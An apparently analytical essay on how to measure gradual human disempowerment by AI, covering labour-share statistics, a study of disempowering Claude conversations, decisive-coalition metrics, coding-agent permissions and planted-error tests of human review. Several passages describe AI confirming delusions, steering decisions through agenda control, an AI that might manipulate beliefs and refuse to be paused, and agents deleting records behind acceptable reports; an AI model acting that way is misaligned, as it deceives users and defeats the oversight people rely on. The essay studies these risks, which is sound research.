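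In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing across the whole American labour market. Its measure was the fraction of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore an earlier mix. The lab found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix changed only a little faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and the faster change had begun before the release.

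These results conflict less than they seem. If young people in the most exposed occupations make up 2 per cent of all workers, a 13 per cent fall in their employment would lower total employment by about a quarter of one per cent, too little to show up in any national measure. Humlum and Vestergaard studied people who already had jobs, and a firm may stop recruiting graduates without affecting its existing staff. Denmark also differs from the United States, and the Danish data end earlier.

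The study of young workers bears most directly on gradual disempowerment, although the losses it found are small in national terms. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms and individuals will stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to do the work. A firm that hires no beginners today will have fewer experts in fifteen years, and it will then depend on AI whether or not anyone chose that. But the same hiring figures would appear if firms had found another way to train people, or if graduates had moved into other occupations where they were needed just as much. Following the cohort would help show whether the early losses were temporary. They were if people who were 22 in 2023 have, by their mid-thirties, reached the pay and seniority that earlier cohorts had at that age.

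All three studies used data from before the models of 2026, which can do far more of an office job, so their methods are more useful than their findings. The researchers could repeat the comparisons each year. If an effect spread from 22-year-olds to 40-year-olds, in order of exposure to AI, it would be hard to attribute to interest rates in 2022.

### How large a break would be visible by 2036

The labour share has a long history, so it is possible to calculate how large an effect of AI would have to be before anyone could see it. Suppose researchers fit a straight line to the ten annual figures from 2027 to 2036 and compare its slope with a trend they fixed beforehand. The uncertainty in the slope is

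standard error = yearly noise ÷ √82.5

The yearly noise is the typical distance between a year's figure and the line. The number 82.5 is the sum of the squared distances, in years, between each year and the middle of the decade. Researchers conventionally treat a slope as different from the trend if they differ by more than about two standard errors (slightly more with only ten points).

The noise in the FRED series was 0.16 percentage points from 2010 to 2019, an unusually calm decade, and 0.98 points from 2014 to 2023, which includes the pandemic.

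The formula also assumes that one year's deviation is unrelated to the next year's, but a recession or a burst of inflation affects the labour share for several years in a row. From 2014 to 2023, the correlation between one year's deviation and the next was about 0.4, and short series tend to understate it. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.5, which makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

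| Yearly noise | Standard error of the slope | Smallest visible break by 2036 | The same, with correlated years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 points (as in 2010–2019) | 0.02 points a year | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.98 points (as in 2014–2023) | 0.11 points a year | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |

The break is the extra fall, beyond the agreed trend, over the nine years from 2027 to 2036. A true break of the size in the table would go unnoticed about half the time. In the noisier case, the break would have to be nearly four points, about half of the fall from 1970 to 2023, to have an 80 per cent chance of being seen.

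The choice of trend matters even more than the noise. The next table extends three trends from the same series, each starting from the 2023 value of 56.8 per cent.

| Trend | Change per year | Labour share in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 2010–2019 | +0.04 points | 57.4% |
| Straight line from 1970 to 2023 | −0.15 points | 54.9% |
| Straight line from 2001 to 2023 | −0.33 points | 52.6% |

If the share is 54 per cent in 2036, it will be more than three points below the first trend, about one point below the second and more than one point above the third. Using the same official data, a proponent could report a large effect of AI and a critic could report that AI had helped workers. The lines that end in 2023 also include a year in which AI might already have had some effect, and the line from 2001 is steeper because it starts at a peak. Still, each of these lines has a defender. EconoTimes'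 *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr also dates the decline from 2001, after decades in which the business measure stayed between 60 and 65 per cent.

Delays and revisions are also a practical problem. The Penn World Table's latest figure is three years old, so its figure for 2036 might not appear until 2039. The quarterly business series comes out within weeks, but statisticians revise it. They cut their first estimate for early 2026 from 54.1 per cent to 53.7. That 0.4-point revision is as large as the smallest break that would be visible in a calm decade with correlated yearly figures.

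None of this would hide a fall as large as the one in Korinek and Suh's model, where the share drops to 37 per cent when machines do 80 per cent of tasks. That is far enough below all three trends to be clear without a statistical test. The national labour share is therefore a reliable indicator of the late stages of the process but a poor one of the early stages, when people could most easily intervene.

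Comparing industries should make smaller effects visible. If prices jump in every industry, the gap in labor's share between the industries most and least exposed to AI hardly changes, so that gap should be less noisy than the national figure and depend less on how one interprets the trend since 1970. If labor's share fell by a similar amount in every industry, that would point more to an older or broader cause than to AI.

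### Income is not control

Even if researchers overcame all these difficulties and showed that AI had lowered the labour share by four percentage points, this would be weak evidence for gradual disempowerment. Benign automation could easily have the same result, and showing that AI caused the fall would not show that people can no longer reverse it. If the chance of such a fall is 60 per cent under gradual disempowerment and 45 per cent under benign automation (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio is 1.33. Someone who began at even odds would then put the probability of gradual disempowerment at 57 per cent.

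Whatever workers lose goes to the owners of capital, who are also people, and some of whom are workers with pensions and savings. A falling labour share might leave most people richer and no less influential if capital is widely held, but with concentrated ownership it would look like the oligarchy that Tom Davidson expects. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, calls the current alarm "vastly misleading" in *The false panic over workers declining share of income*. ITIF is right that a smaller share need not mean a smaller income, but relative disempowerment is about influence rather than living standards.

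A high labour share does not guarantee influence either. In 1950 American workers received almost 63 per cent of GDP, yet most Black citizens in the South could not vote. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared points out that the share can rise because the highest earners are doing better while the low-paid fall behind. If a few hundred AI researchers earned enormous salaries and everyone else lost their jobs, the labour share could stay fairly high for some time.

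Workers' leverage comes from the harm they could do by refusing to work, and their pay is only a rough guide to that harm. Train drivers earn a tiny part of national income, but a city stops when they strike. If software could replace them at an hour's notice, implicit alignment would weaken even if the railway kept all of them on full pay, and the labour share would not change until the first redundancies. A steady labour share is therefore weaker reassurance than it looks once AI can do the work, and the outcome of strikes in exposed occupations would be useful evidence as well. Workers' political leverage also depends on how much revenue governments raise from taxes on labour.

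People who think ordinary workers were losing influence long before AI can cite the fall in the labour share since 2001 as their best evidence, so proponents of gradual disempowerment can't also count it as evidence for their view.

Suppose that by the end of 2031 AI can do most office jobs as well as a strong professional, at no greater cost. It would count against the hypothesis if, by 2036, hours worked and the labour share had changed about as much in the most exposed industries as in the least exposed ones, and workers in the most exposed industries still won concessions by striking. Employers would then still need people five years after they could have replaced them. It would count for the hypothesis if the labour share had fallen by at least ten percentage points more in the most exposed industries than in the least exposed ones, hours had fallen with it, and strikes no longer cost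 employers anything. Neither another record low in the national labour share nor another year of rising wages would settle the question.

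## When handing over judgement feels like help

Income statistics record what people earn but not who makes their decisions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied those decisions more directly in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, so proponents have begun some of the measuring they called for. In a small share of conversations, users let Claude decide what to believe, whom to blame or what to write to a partner, and they tended to like these conversations.

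### What the conversations contain

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure them into putting economic needs first when that isn't their own priority. It might also draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

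A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could have one of these effects. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about their own health. The doctor could disempower the patient, but doesn't as long as the treatment serves what the patient considers their best interest.

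The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out those with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form of distortion. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient, because a model that rated every conversation mild would meet it for all those that people had not rated severe. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. The table includes some figures from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

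| What AI may distort | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude for moral judgement in general | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

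The last column counts both moderate and severe cases, such as conversations in which the user had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. These counts are probably too low, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never tell it.

If 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of them. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Some users had Claude script their romantic messages, including which emojis to use and when to send them. Others sent messages it had drafted and immediately regretted it.

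The researchers studied ratings and trends in over 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

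The proportion of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. A change in which conversations people rate might explain it. If users rate 1,000 conversations a month, 20 of which have disempowerment potential, and a better model eliminates 200 that were complaints about basic errors, the proportion rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent even though people rely on AI no more than before.

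High ratings are worrying because companies train AI partly on human preferences. If people reward an AI for taking over their judgement, training could make it do so more often. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts that invited such responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each, and a preference model, which predicts what human raters would favour, picked the best. This selection did not change the rate of disempowering responses much, so in this test, at least, users' high ratings for such responses did not carry over into training.

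### Individuals and institutions

None of these figures measure influence over institutions. By the researchers' definition, even a prisoner can be situationally empowered, as long as they understand their circumstances and act on their own values within them, and so can a citizen whose vote no longer changes anything. Someone who lets Claude write all their love letters has given up something important, but their bank, employer and government need them as much as before.

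Sharma and colleagues suggest a link. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win customers with work that doesn't reflect human values, they expect more of the economy and culture to drift away from those values. To test this, researchers would have to compare what these teams produce with what people produce alone and see which sells better, and conversation transcripts contain neither kind of evidence.

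Anthropic emphasises that Claude was not pushing users in a particular direction. Users asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and Claude obliged. Automation can be benign however many decisions people hand over, as long as they can take them back, but a single conversation can't show whether they can.

The researchers also write that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. If so, a rate of zero would not have counted against the hypothesis, and a rate ten times higher would have been weak evidence for it. The study is more useful as a warning about treating user approval as evidence, because it found that people can approve of an AI while it is undermining their judgement.

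### Why good news fits both hypotheses

Measures of how well a whole society is doing have the same weakness. Kulveit and colleagues write that an economy might appear to be thriving by traditional metrics, with rapid growth and technological progress, while people are losing influence. A state that relied on AI might look efficient and even benevolent, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that in the short run the change "probably looks really good for the average human", because almost all goods and services become cheaper. He also expects AI advisers to help politicians represent voters better at first. He thinks people could be comfortable for a long time while already somewhat disempowered. The frightening phase would come after the machine economy had doubled enough times to make land, energy or some other basic resource scarce.

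We would expect growth, wide adoption and satisfied users under benign automation as well as under gradual disempowerment. If each has a probability between 85 and 90 per cent under either hypothesis, each likelihood ratio lies between 0.94 and 1.06. Someone who started at even odds and saw all three would still put the probability of gradual disempowerment between 46 and 54 per cent.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost any power that matters, and many people would just be glad of the extra work getting done. The post suggests combining adoption figures with interviews and other signs of disempowerment. These include people being unable to predict what a system will do, saying they feel disempowered, or approving its decisions without really checking them. Researchers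 can test for the last of these by planting errors. The ratings from Claude's users are a reason not to rely much on what people say they feel.

Satisfaction can conceal a loss of influence. Suppose an institution uses AI to make 100 decisions, and in 95 of them the people affected want what the system would do anyway. In the five where they want something else, they get their way four times under benign automation but only once under gradual disempowerment.

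| Observation | Benign automation | Gradual disempowerment | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People get what they want in a decision chosen at random | 99% | 96% | 0.97 |
| People get their way after disagreeing with the system | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| People don't get their way after disagreeing | 20% | 80% | 4 |

About 45 satisfied people, chosen at random, would provide as much evidence as one case in which people disagreed with the system and got their way. Even this figure assumes that the researcher knows exactly how often people agree with the system. If they agreed in nearly 99 decisions out of 100 instead of 95, gradual disempowerment would also give 99 per cent of people what they wanted. The researcher then couldn't distinguish the two hypotheses by asking people whether they were satisfied, however many people were asked. AI could cause this extra agreement by shaping people's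 tastes and opinions.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the distinction. Suppose a room has one button for warm and one for cold. In one version the buttons control the temperature, and in another an assistant warms and cools the room on its own schedule, whatever the occupant presses. Both temperatures still occur, so a measure of which outcomes remain accessible would be the same for both versions. Empowerment, in the technical sense, measures how much information a person's actions give about what happens next. If the occupant presses each button half the time, empowerment is one bit in the first version and zero in the second, even if the assistant's schedule suits the occupant perfectly.

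This measure can also mislead. The forum post describes an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. Each button might change a great deal, but the person holding the remote would not have much power.

### Conflict, exit and correction

Better evidence comes from what happens when people disagree with a system, try to do without it or try to change it. A disagreement is informative only if the institution would lose something by giving way. OpenAI's customers got GPT-4o back, but they were asking for more of something the company already sold. A harder test would be whether a company uses less AI when its customers want it to, even if it then has to pay more staff.

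Trying to do without AI shows whether people still have an alternative. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index of disempowerment as what a person could have attained alone minus what they can expect when relying on an AI adviser, both judged by the person's original goals. Someone who could score 60 alone and scores 75 with advice has an index of −15, so they are better off. If they later come to depend on the adviser and can expect only 50, the index is +10. The paper's model leaves out advisers that change people's goals. Even so, what a person in the model can secure while ignoring the adviser shrinks as the adviser's influence grows.

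Dependence by itself is weak evidence of disempowerment, though. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a navigator who has GPS but can no longer steer by the stars is no less empowered. If the probability that people can't do a task without AI is 0.8 under gradual disempowerment and 0.5 under benign automation, finding that they can't has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in favour of disempowerment. Finding that they can has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, which is stronger evidence against it.

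Attempts at correction provide the most direct evidence of whether a loss of influence is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that more automation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment; people must have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. A society that had delegated nearly everything but could still take it back would not meet that definition. The success rate of ordinary corrections may mislead because people may stop attempting those they expect to fail. Researchers therefore need to choose which corrections to request, or at least make the requests comparable.

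### An experiment with tenants

Disagreement is probably the easiest of these to study experimentally. Suppose a government subsidises AI that schedules repairs for social landlords, which rent out homes below the market price. The government draws lots to decide which landlords get the AI first. In 2028, 100 landlords install it and stop employing schedulers, while another 100 keep their schedulers until 2034.

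In 2027, before any of this, researchers ask the tenants of all 200 landlords what they would like to change. In 2032, each landlord's tenants vote for two requests from that list. One must save the landlord money, such as grouping repairs by street, and the other must raise the cost of repairs by about 2 per cent, such as visiting elderly tenants first. A year later, the researchers check the repair records to see which requests took effect.

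Because the government assigned the groups by lot, an older decline in tenants' influence should affect both equally. The money-saving requests show whether landlords with AI are slower to make changes of any kind. The list dates from 2027 because four years of talking to an AI might have changed what tenants wanted.

Benign automation predicts that the two groups will carry out the costly requests equally often. Landlords with AI might even do better, since changing a setting is easier than retraining staff. Gradual disempowerment predicts that landlords with AI will do worse, because they no longer have schedulers who hear from angry tenants and might balk at ignoring them. If about half the costly requests take effect, the difference between the groups has a standard error of seven percentage points. The study would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points.

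Suppose the probability of finding a gap that large is 45 per cent under gradual disempowerment and 10 per cent under benign automation. I made up both numbers. I set the first below one half because four years may be too short for such a gap to appear and regulators will still be watching.

Finding a gap has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, and finding no gap has a ratio of 0.61 (0.55 ÷ 0.9). Someone who started at even odds that the mechanism operates among these landlords would move to 82 per cent after finding a gap, or 38 per cent after finding none.

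### Whether to wait for a visible difference

A sceptic could reply that if the hypotheses predict nearly the same world for decades, the difference between them should matter little today. Decades of growth and satisfied users would give nobody a reason to grow more confident in gradual disempowerment. People could also invent many other theories with equally little support, such as that AI will make people miserable for thirty years and powerful afterwards, and a government can't take expensive precautions against all of them.

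Proponents answer that waiting is risky. Kulveit and colleagues warn that disempowerment may undermine the usual ways of correcting course and leave people unable to recover. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people have a lot of influence now but coordinate badly, and that they may lose that influence before they learn to coordinate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might cede authority before they detect subtle losses of control, though it suggests that studies over time might reveal the losses earlier.

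This is a good reason to act on a risk before it is certain, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. Suppose precautions would halve the risk but mean giving up 1 per cent of everything at stake. They are worth taking if the risk is 5 per cent, because they save 2.5 per cent on average, but not if it is 1 per cent, because they save only half a per cent. Proponents still need evidence that the risk is closer to the higher figure.

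They can look for it without waiting decades. If the window is closing, people should find it harder to get their way as AI takes over more of the work. Researchers could repeat the tenants' votes every few years. If the success rate held steady while AI went from handling a fifth of the work to nearly all of it, there would be less reason to hurry. The sceptic is right that growth and satisfaction reveal little, but disagreements between people and the systems that serve them are already common enough to study.

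If landlords that had relied on AI for four years carried out costly requests as often as landlords with human schedulers, that would count against gradual disempowerment. The hypothesis would gain support if the landlords relying on AI carried out costly requests at least 20 percentage points less often, with no similar gap for requests that saved money. Neither a further rise in the share of conversations with disempowerment potential nor better user ratings would settle the question.

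## Measuring who actually decides

The tenants' votes would show whether people get what they ask for. Another approach is to work out whose agreement an institution's decisions need. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the nonprofit research organisation RAND, propose three metrics for this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

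### Counting coalitions

A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the whole group must share that preference, whatever everyone else wants. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) traces this standard definition to the economist Kenneth Arrow. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members.

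Moon and Boudreaux's metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions (groups that can decide), the size of the minimal ones, and their composition (how many members are people and how many are AI systems). On a five-seat board that decides by majority, any group of three or more directors is decisive. That makes 16 decisive coalitions, of which the ten groups of three are minimal. The table shows how their composition changes as AI takes over seats.

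| Seats held by AI | All human | One AI | Two AIs | Three AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Moon and Boudreaux call it AI enfranchisement when AI gains a vote in this way. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, and only their composition changes. In human disenfranchisement, another of their pathways, fewer people take part. If the company abolished two of the five seats, there would be three minimal coalitions of two, all human.

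The number of all-human coalitions is a poor measure of how much each added AI seat matters. It falls by six when AI gets its first seat and by only one when AI gets its third, but the third seat lets AI outvote all the people on the board. With two AI seats, the three human directors still win whenever they agree. If they split two to one, the AI directors can choose the winning side. If both AI directors run the same model and always vote together, they need only one human ally to win.

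Different kinds of board decision may also need different majorities. Suppose it takes four votes to remove a director. With AI in two seats, every group of four includes at least one AI, so the three human directors could win every ordinary vote and still be unable to remove one AI without the other's vote. Under benign automation people keep the power to withdraw AI, so whether they can win this vote matters most. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would take human expertise and institutional knowledge as well as votes.

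### One coalition that decides everything

Moon and Boudreaux's model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. A standard argument in social choice theory leads to the same structure. Suppose a water company's five human directors rank three plans as follows.

| Directors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lower bills | Repair pipes | Build a reservoir |
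| 3 | Repair pipes | Build a reservoir | Lower bills |
| 4 and 5 | Build a reservoir | Lower bills | Repair pipes |

Directors 1, 2 and 3 prefer repairs to a reservoir, and directors 3, 4 and 5 prefer a reservoir to lower bills. If both trios are decisive, a consistent board must rank repairs above lower bills. But only director 3 prefers repairs to lower bills, so on that choice director 3 must be able to overrule everyone else. Majority voting doesn't give director 3 this power, but it makes the board's ranking inconsistent, because the board prefers repairs to a reservoir, a reservoir to lower bills, and lower bills to repairs.

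More generally, if a rule always produces a consistent ranking, and ranks any two options only by how members rank those two, the overlap between any two decisive coalitions is also decisive. In a finite group, taking overlaps repeatedly leads to one decisive coalition that is part of all the others. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) states that the decisive coalitions in such a family are exactly this one and every larger group that contains it.

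A group can have a single minimal coalition without any AI. On a board that must be unanimous, that coalition is all the members, and in a company whose founder holds most of the votes, it is the founder alone. Finding only one minimal coalition is therefore evidence of gradual disempowerment only if the coalition includes AI, and the evidence is stronger if people have dropped out of it.

The structure doesn't make the loss permanent either, since a unanimous board could vote to change its rules tomorrow. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three other reasons the loss could be permanent: AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. All three are empirical claims that could be false, and the second and third can be tested long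 before anyone reaches the end state.

### When AI chooses the options

The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI has no vote but shapes the options that people see. Suppose an AI decides the order in which the water company's directors vote on their three plans. If the first vote is between the reservoir and lower bills, the reservoir wins, then loses to repairs. If the first vote is between repairs and the reservoir, repairs win, then lose to lower bills. If the first vote is between lower bills and repairs, lower bills win, then lose to the reservoir. As long as the directors vote for what they prefer at each stage, the AI can get any of the three plans adopted, and a human majority will have approved every step.

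None of the three metrics reflects the AI's control of the agenda when applied to the directors' votes, because there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, all of them human. The metrics do reflect it if researchers ask who has to cooperate to bring about a particular outcome. Suppose the AI selects two plans out of twenty for the board to consider. For any given plan to pass, the AI has to put it forward and three directors have to vote for it, so each of the ten minimal coalitions has four members, including the AI.

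To count this way, researchers have to know that the AI is selecting the options. Boudreaux calls agenda control practically invisible, because people never hear of the options the AI leaves out. Researchers also need a baseline, because before AI a company secretary or a senior official may have drawn up the list, and directors then had no more control over it than they do now.

Formal measures of power from reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, are more sensitive to missing options. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests one called POWER, which is roughly how well someone could do from their current position, averaged over many possible goals. In a simplified version, each plan is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to a board, which picks the best one. The best of n plans is worth n ÷ (n + 1) on average, so cutting the list from twenty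 plans to two lowers the board's expected value from 0.95 to 0.67, even though the directors keep all their votes.

The random goals are also the measure's weakness. If no director would have supported the eighteen missing plans, the number falls just as far, although nobody has lost anything they wanted. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a related metric of human power for AI systems to increase. An AI pursuing it would have many desirable incentives, but it might also manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to let them pause it. The analysis leaves out people's ability to influence what other people can achieve, which is a serious gap here because influencing other people is most of what voters, directors and trade unions do.

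### Who can act alone in existing systems

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) counts minimal coalitions in Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, three programs in which an AI edits files and runs commands on someone's computer. It lists 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as deleting a file outside the project, and identifies which combinations of user, AI assistant and AI reviewer could bring about each outcome under 13 settings.

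When Codex has to ask for approval, the assistant can bring about 53 per cent of the achievable outcomes alone. With full access, it can bring about all of them alone, though the number of achievable outcomes rises only from 597 to 599. The difference is therefore clear from which coalitions can bring about each outcome, but not from a list of what the system can do.

Chen and colleagues also warn about using the size of minimal coalitions by itself. In Gemini's default mode, an outcome needs an average of 1.86 participants, and the user has to confirm 473 of the 552 achievable outcomes. In a more permissive mode with an added AI reviewer, the average rises to 1.99, even though the user has to confirm only seven outcomes. In a similar Codex mode, an AI replaces the user as reviewer and the average stays exactly the same.

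These figures describe what each setting allows, not what users do with it. Someone who approves every request without reading it still counts as a necessary participant, as does a director who always votes as an AI advises.

### Planting errors

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice. A fall in how often people override AI could be a sign of this, and Boudreaux lists override rates among the trends to measure, but overrides also become rarer when AI improves. Suppose that 10 per cent of an AI's decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, so they override 8 per cent of decisions. Overrides would fall to 1.6 per cent if the AI improved until only 2 per cent of its decisions were wrong, or if the AI stayed the same and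 inattentive reviewers caught only 16 per cent of the mistakes.

A planted-error test distinguishes these cases because the tester controls the number of mistakes. The tester mixes files that reviewers ought to reject into their normal work and records how many they let through. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists a similar option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees.

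Airports have done this on a large scale. Real weapons are so rare in luggage that screeners get little practice at finding them. Many airports therefore use software that projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of passengers' bags. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many countries require the system by regulation, and it is also used to identify screeners who miss too much.

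Visual artefacts can give away the fake images. Screeners who rated a representative sample found artefacts in 24 per cent of them. If screeners caught every image with an artefact and 60 per cent of the others, they would score about 70 per cent on the test, but their chance of finding a real gun would be nearer 60 per cent. Planted errors in loan files or benefit claims could similarly overstate how often reviewers catch AI's mistakes, if the planted errors are cruder than the real ones.

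A test of human review has to include sound decisions as well as planted errors, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible results, depending on whether the bag contains a threat and whether the screener reports one. A test of human review needs the same four.

Knowing what reviewers would have caught without AI also helps show who decides. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes but relied on some of them. The study counted reliance on a mistake as over-reliance only when people without the assistant had judged the same requirement correctly. Without this comparison, researchers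 could mistake an old habit for gradual disempowerment by AI, since many officials signed papers without reading them before AI existed.

### Objections nobody acts on

A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that planted errors will mostly reveal the failures that testers expect, and will miss institutional reasons for not acting. A reviewer may see the mistake but keep quiet because reporting it would create a legal liability, or may report it and wait months for the institution to respond. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that reviewers lack real authority to override a system if doing so counts against them professionally under a target for how many cases they process.

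The airport test has this limitation too. It shows whether the screener notices a projected gun, but there is no gun in the bag, so it can't show whether a supervisor would hold up a crowded checkpoint to search for one.

Testers can answer much of the objection by following each planted error until the institution either corrects the decision or lets it stand. To avoid harming anyone, they would use test applicants, as in the home loan example. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers report, and the correction rate is the share of those reports that change the decision within, say, 60 days. A low catch rate points to inattention or poor training, while a low correction rate is closer to what the hypothesis describes, because it means people noticed an error, objected and could not change the decision.

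A test that plants errors only in an AI agent's reports will miss failures that don't appear in them. For example, an agent might produce an acceptable report after deleting records it should have kept. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

Agenda control needs a separate test. For one decision in ten, chosen at random, staff could draw up a second list of options without AI, and the board could vote on the combined list without knowing where each option came from. If the board often chooses an option the AI left out, the AI's selection is changing what the board decides. Staff will sometimes think of a good option that an AI missed by accident, so a change over time in how often the board chooses such options would be better evidence than the rate in any one year.

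### Ten years of data

Little of this information exists. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most empirical work on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. Moon and Boudreaux want governments and organisations to track the composition of decisive coalitions over time, and Boudreaux says that RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

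For each important type of decision, an agency or company would have to publish every year:

- who can approve, block or reverse the decision, and who can withdraw the AI, including any outside supplier whose help this needs;
- how much of the work AI does, and whether it selects the options;
- the catch rate, the correction rate and the share of sound decisions that reviewers wrongly rejected;
- how often an option that the AI had left out won the vote.

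An outside body would need to run the tests, since an institution that tests its own reviewers has an incentive to plant easy errors. Small tests would be enough. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of planted errors in 2027, planting 100 errors that year and another 100 in 2036 would give nearly a 90 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 60 per cent. Testing every year is still worthwhile, because people's reliance on a system can change direction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

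A fall in the catch rate would be weaker evidence of disempowerment than it seems. People become less vigilant when mistakes are rare, which is why airports test screeners with fake guns, and mistakes should become rare under benign automation too. The correction rate is better for distinguishing disempowerment from benign automation. The table uses invented probabilities that each rate will fall by at least 20 percentage points between 2027 and 2036, in institutions where AI goes from preparing few decisions to nearly all of them.

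| Measure | Chance of a fall under gradual disempowerment | Chance of a fall under benign automation | Likelihood ratio if it falls | Likelihood ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Correction rate | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |

On these figures, a fall in the correction rate would raise someone's probability of gradual disempowerment from 50 to 80 per cent. If neither rate fell, and the two results were independent, the combined ratio would be 0.44 and the probability would drop from 50 to 31 per cent. The results probably aren't independent, since a well-run institution is likely to do well on both, so the drop should be somewhat smaller.

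The results would count against gradual disempowerment if the correction rate in 2036 were within five percentage points of its 2027 level at institutions where AI prepares nearly every decision and selects the options, and if omitted options won no more often than before. A fall of at least 20 points would count for the hypothesis if institutions where people still prepared the cases had no similar fall. Neither a lower override rate nor an organisation chart on which a person holds every vote would be evidence either way.

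## Human review at companies that use AI most

Employees can correct an AI's decisions only while their employer pays them to, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make employers stop. They argue that companies with strict human oversight would probably face "a significant competitive disadvantage" against rivals willing to hand control to AI, and might become uncompetitive altogether. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* applies the argument to AI companies. Whichever company automates its research first could gain a decisive lead, so all of them have a strong incentive to remove people from the process.

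AI companies are a good place to test the claim that AI will gradually disempower people. They compete hard, their staff adopted AI early, and much of their work is programming, which AI does well. If human review survived there even after AI had become much better, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Its disappearance would be weaker evidence for the claim, since companies may also stop checking code simply because it is good.

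### What review costs

A software team might need ten hours to make a change, including one hour for a colleague to review it. If AI speeds up everything except the review, the review takes up a growing share of the total, and the team gains more by dropping it.

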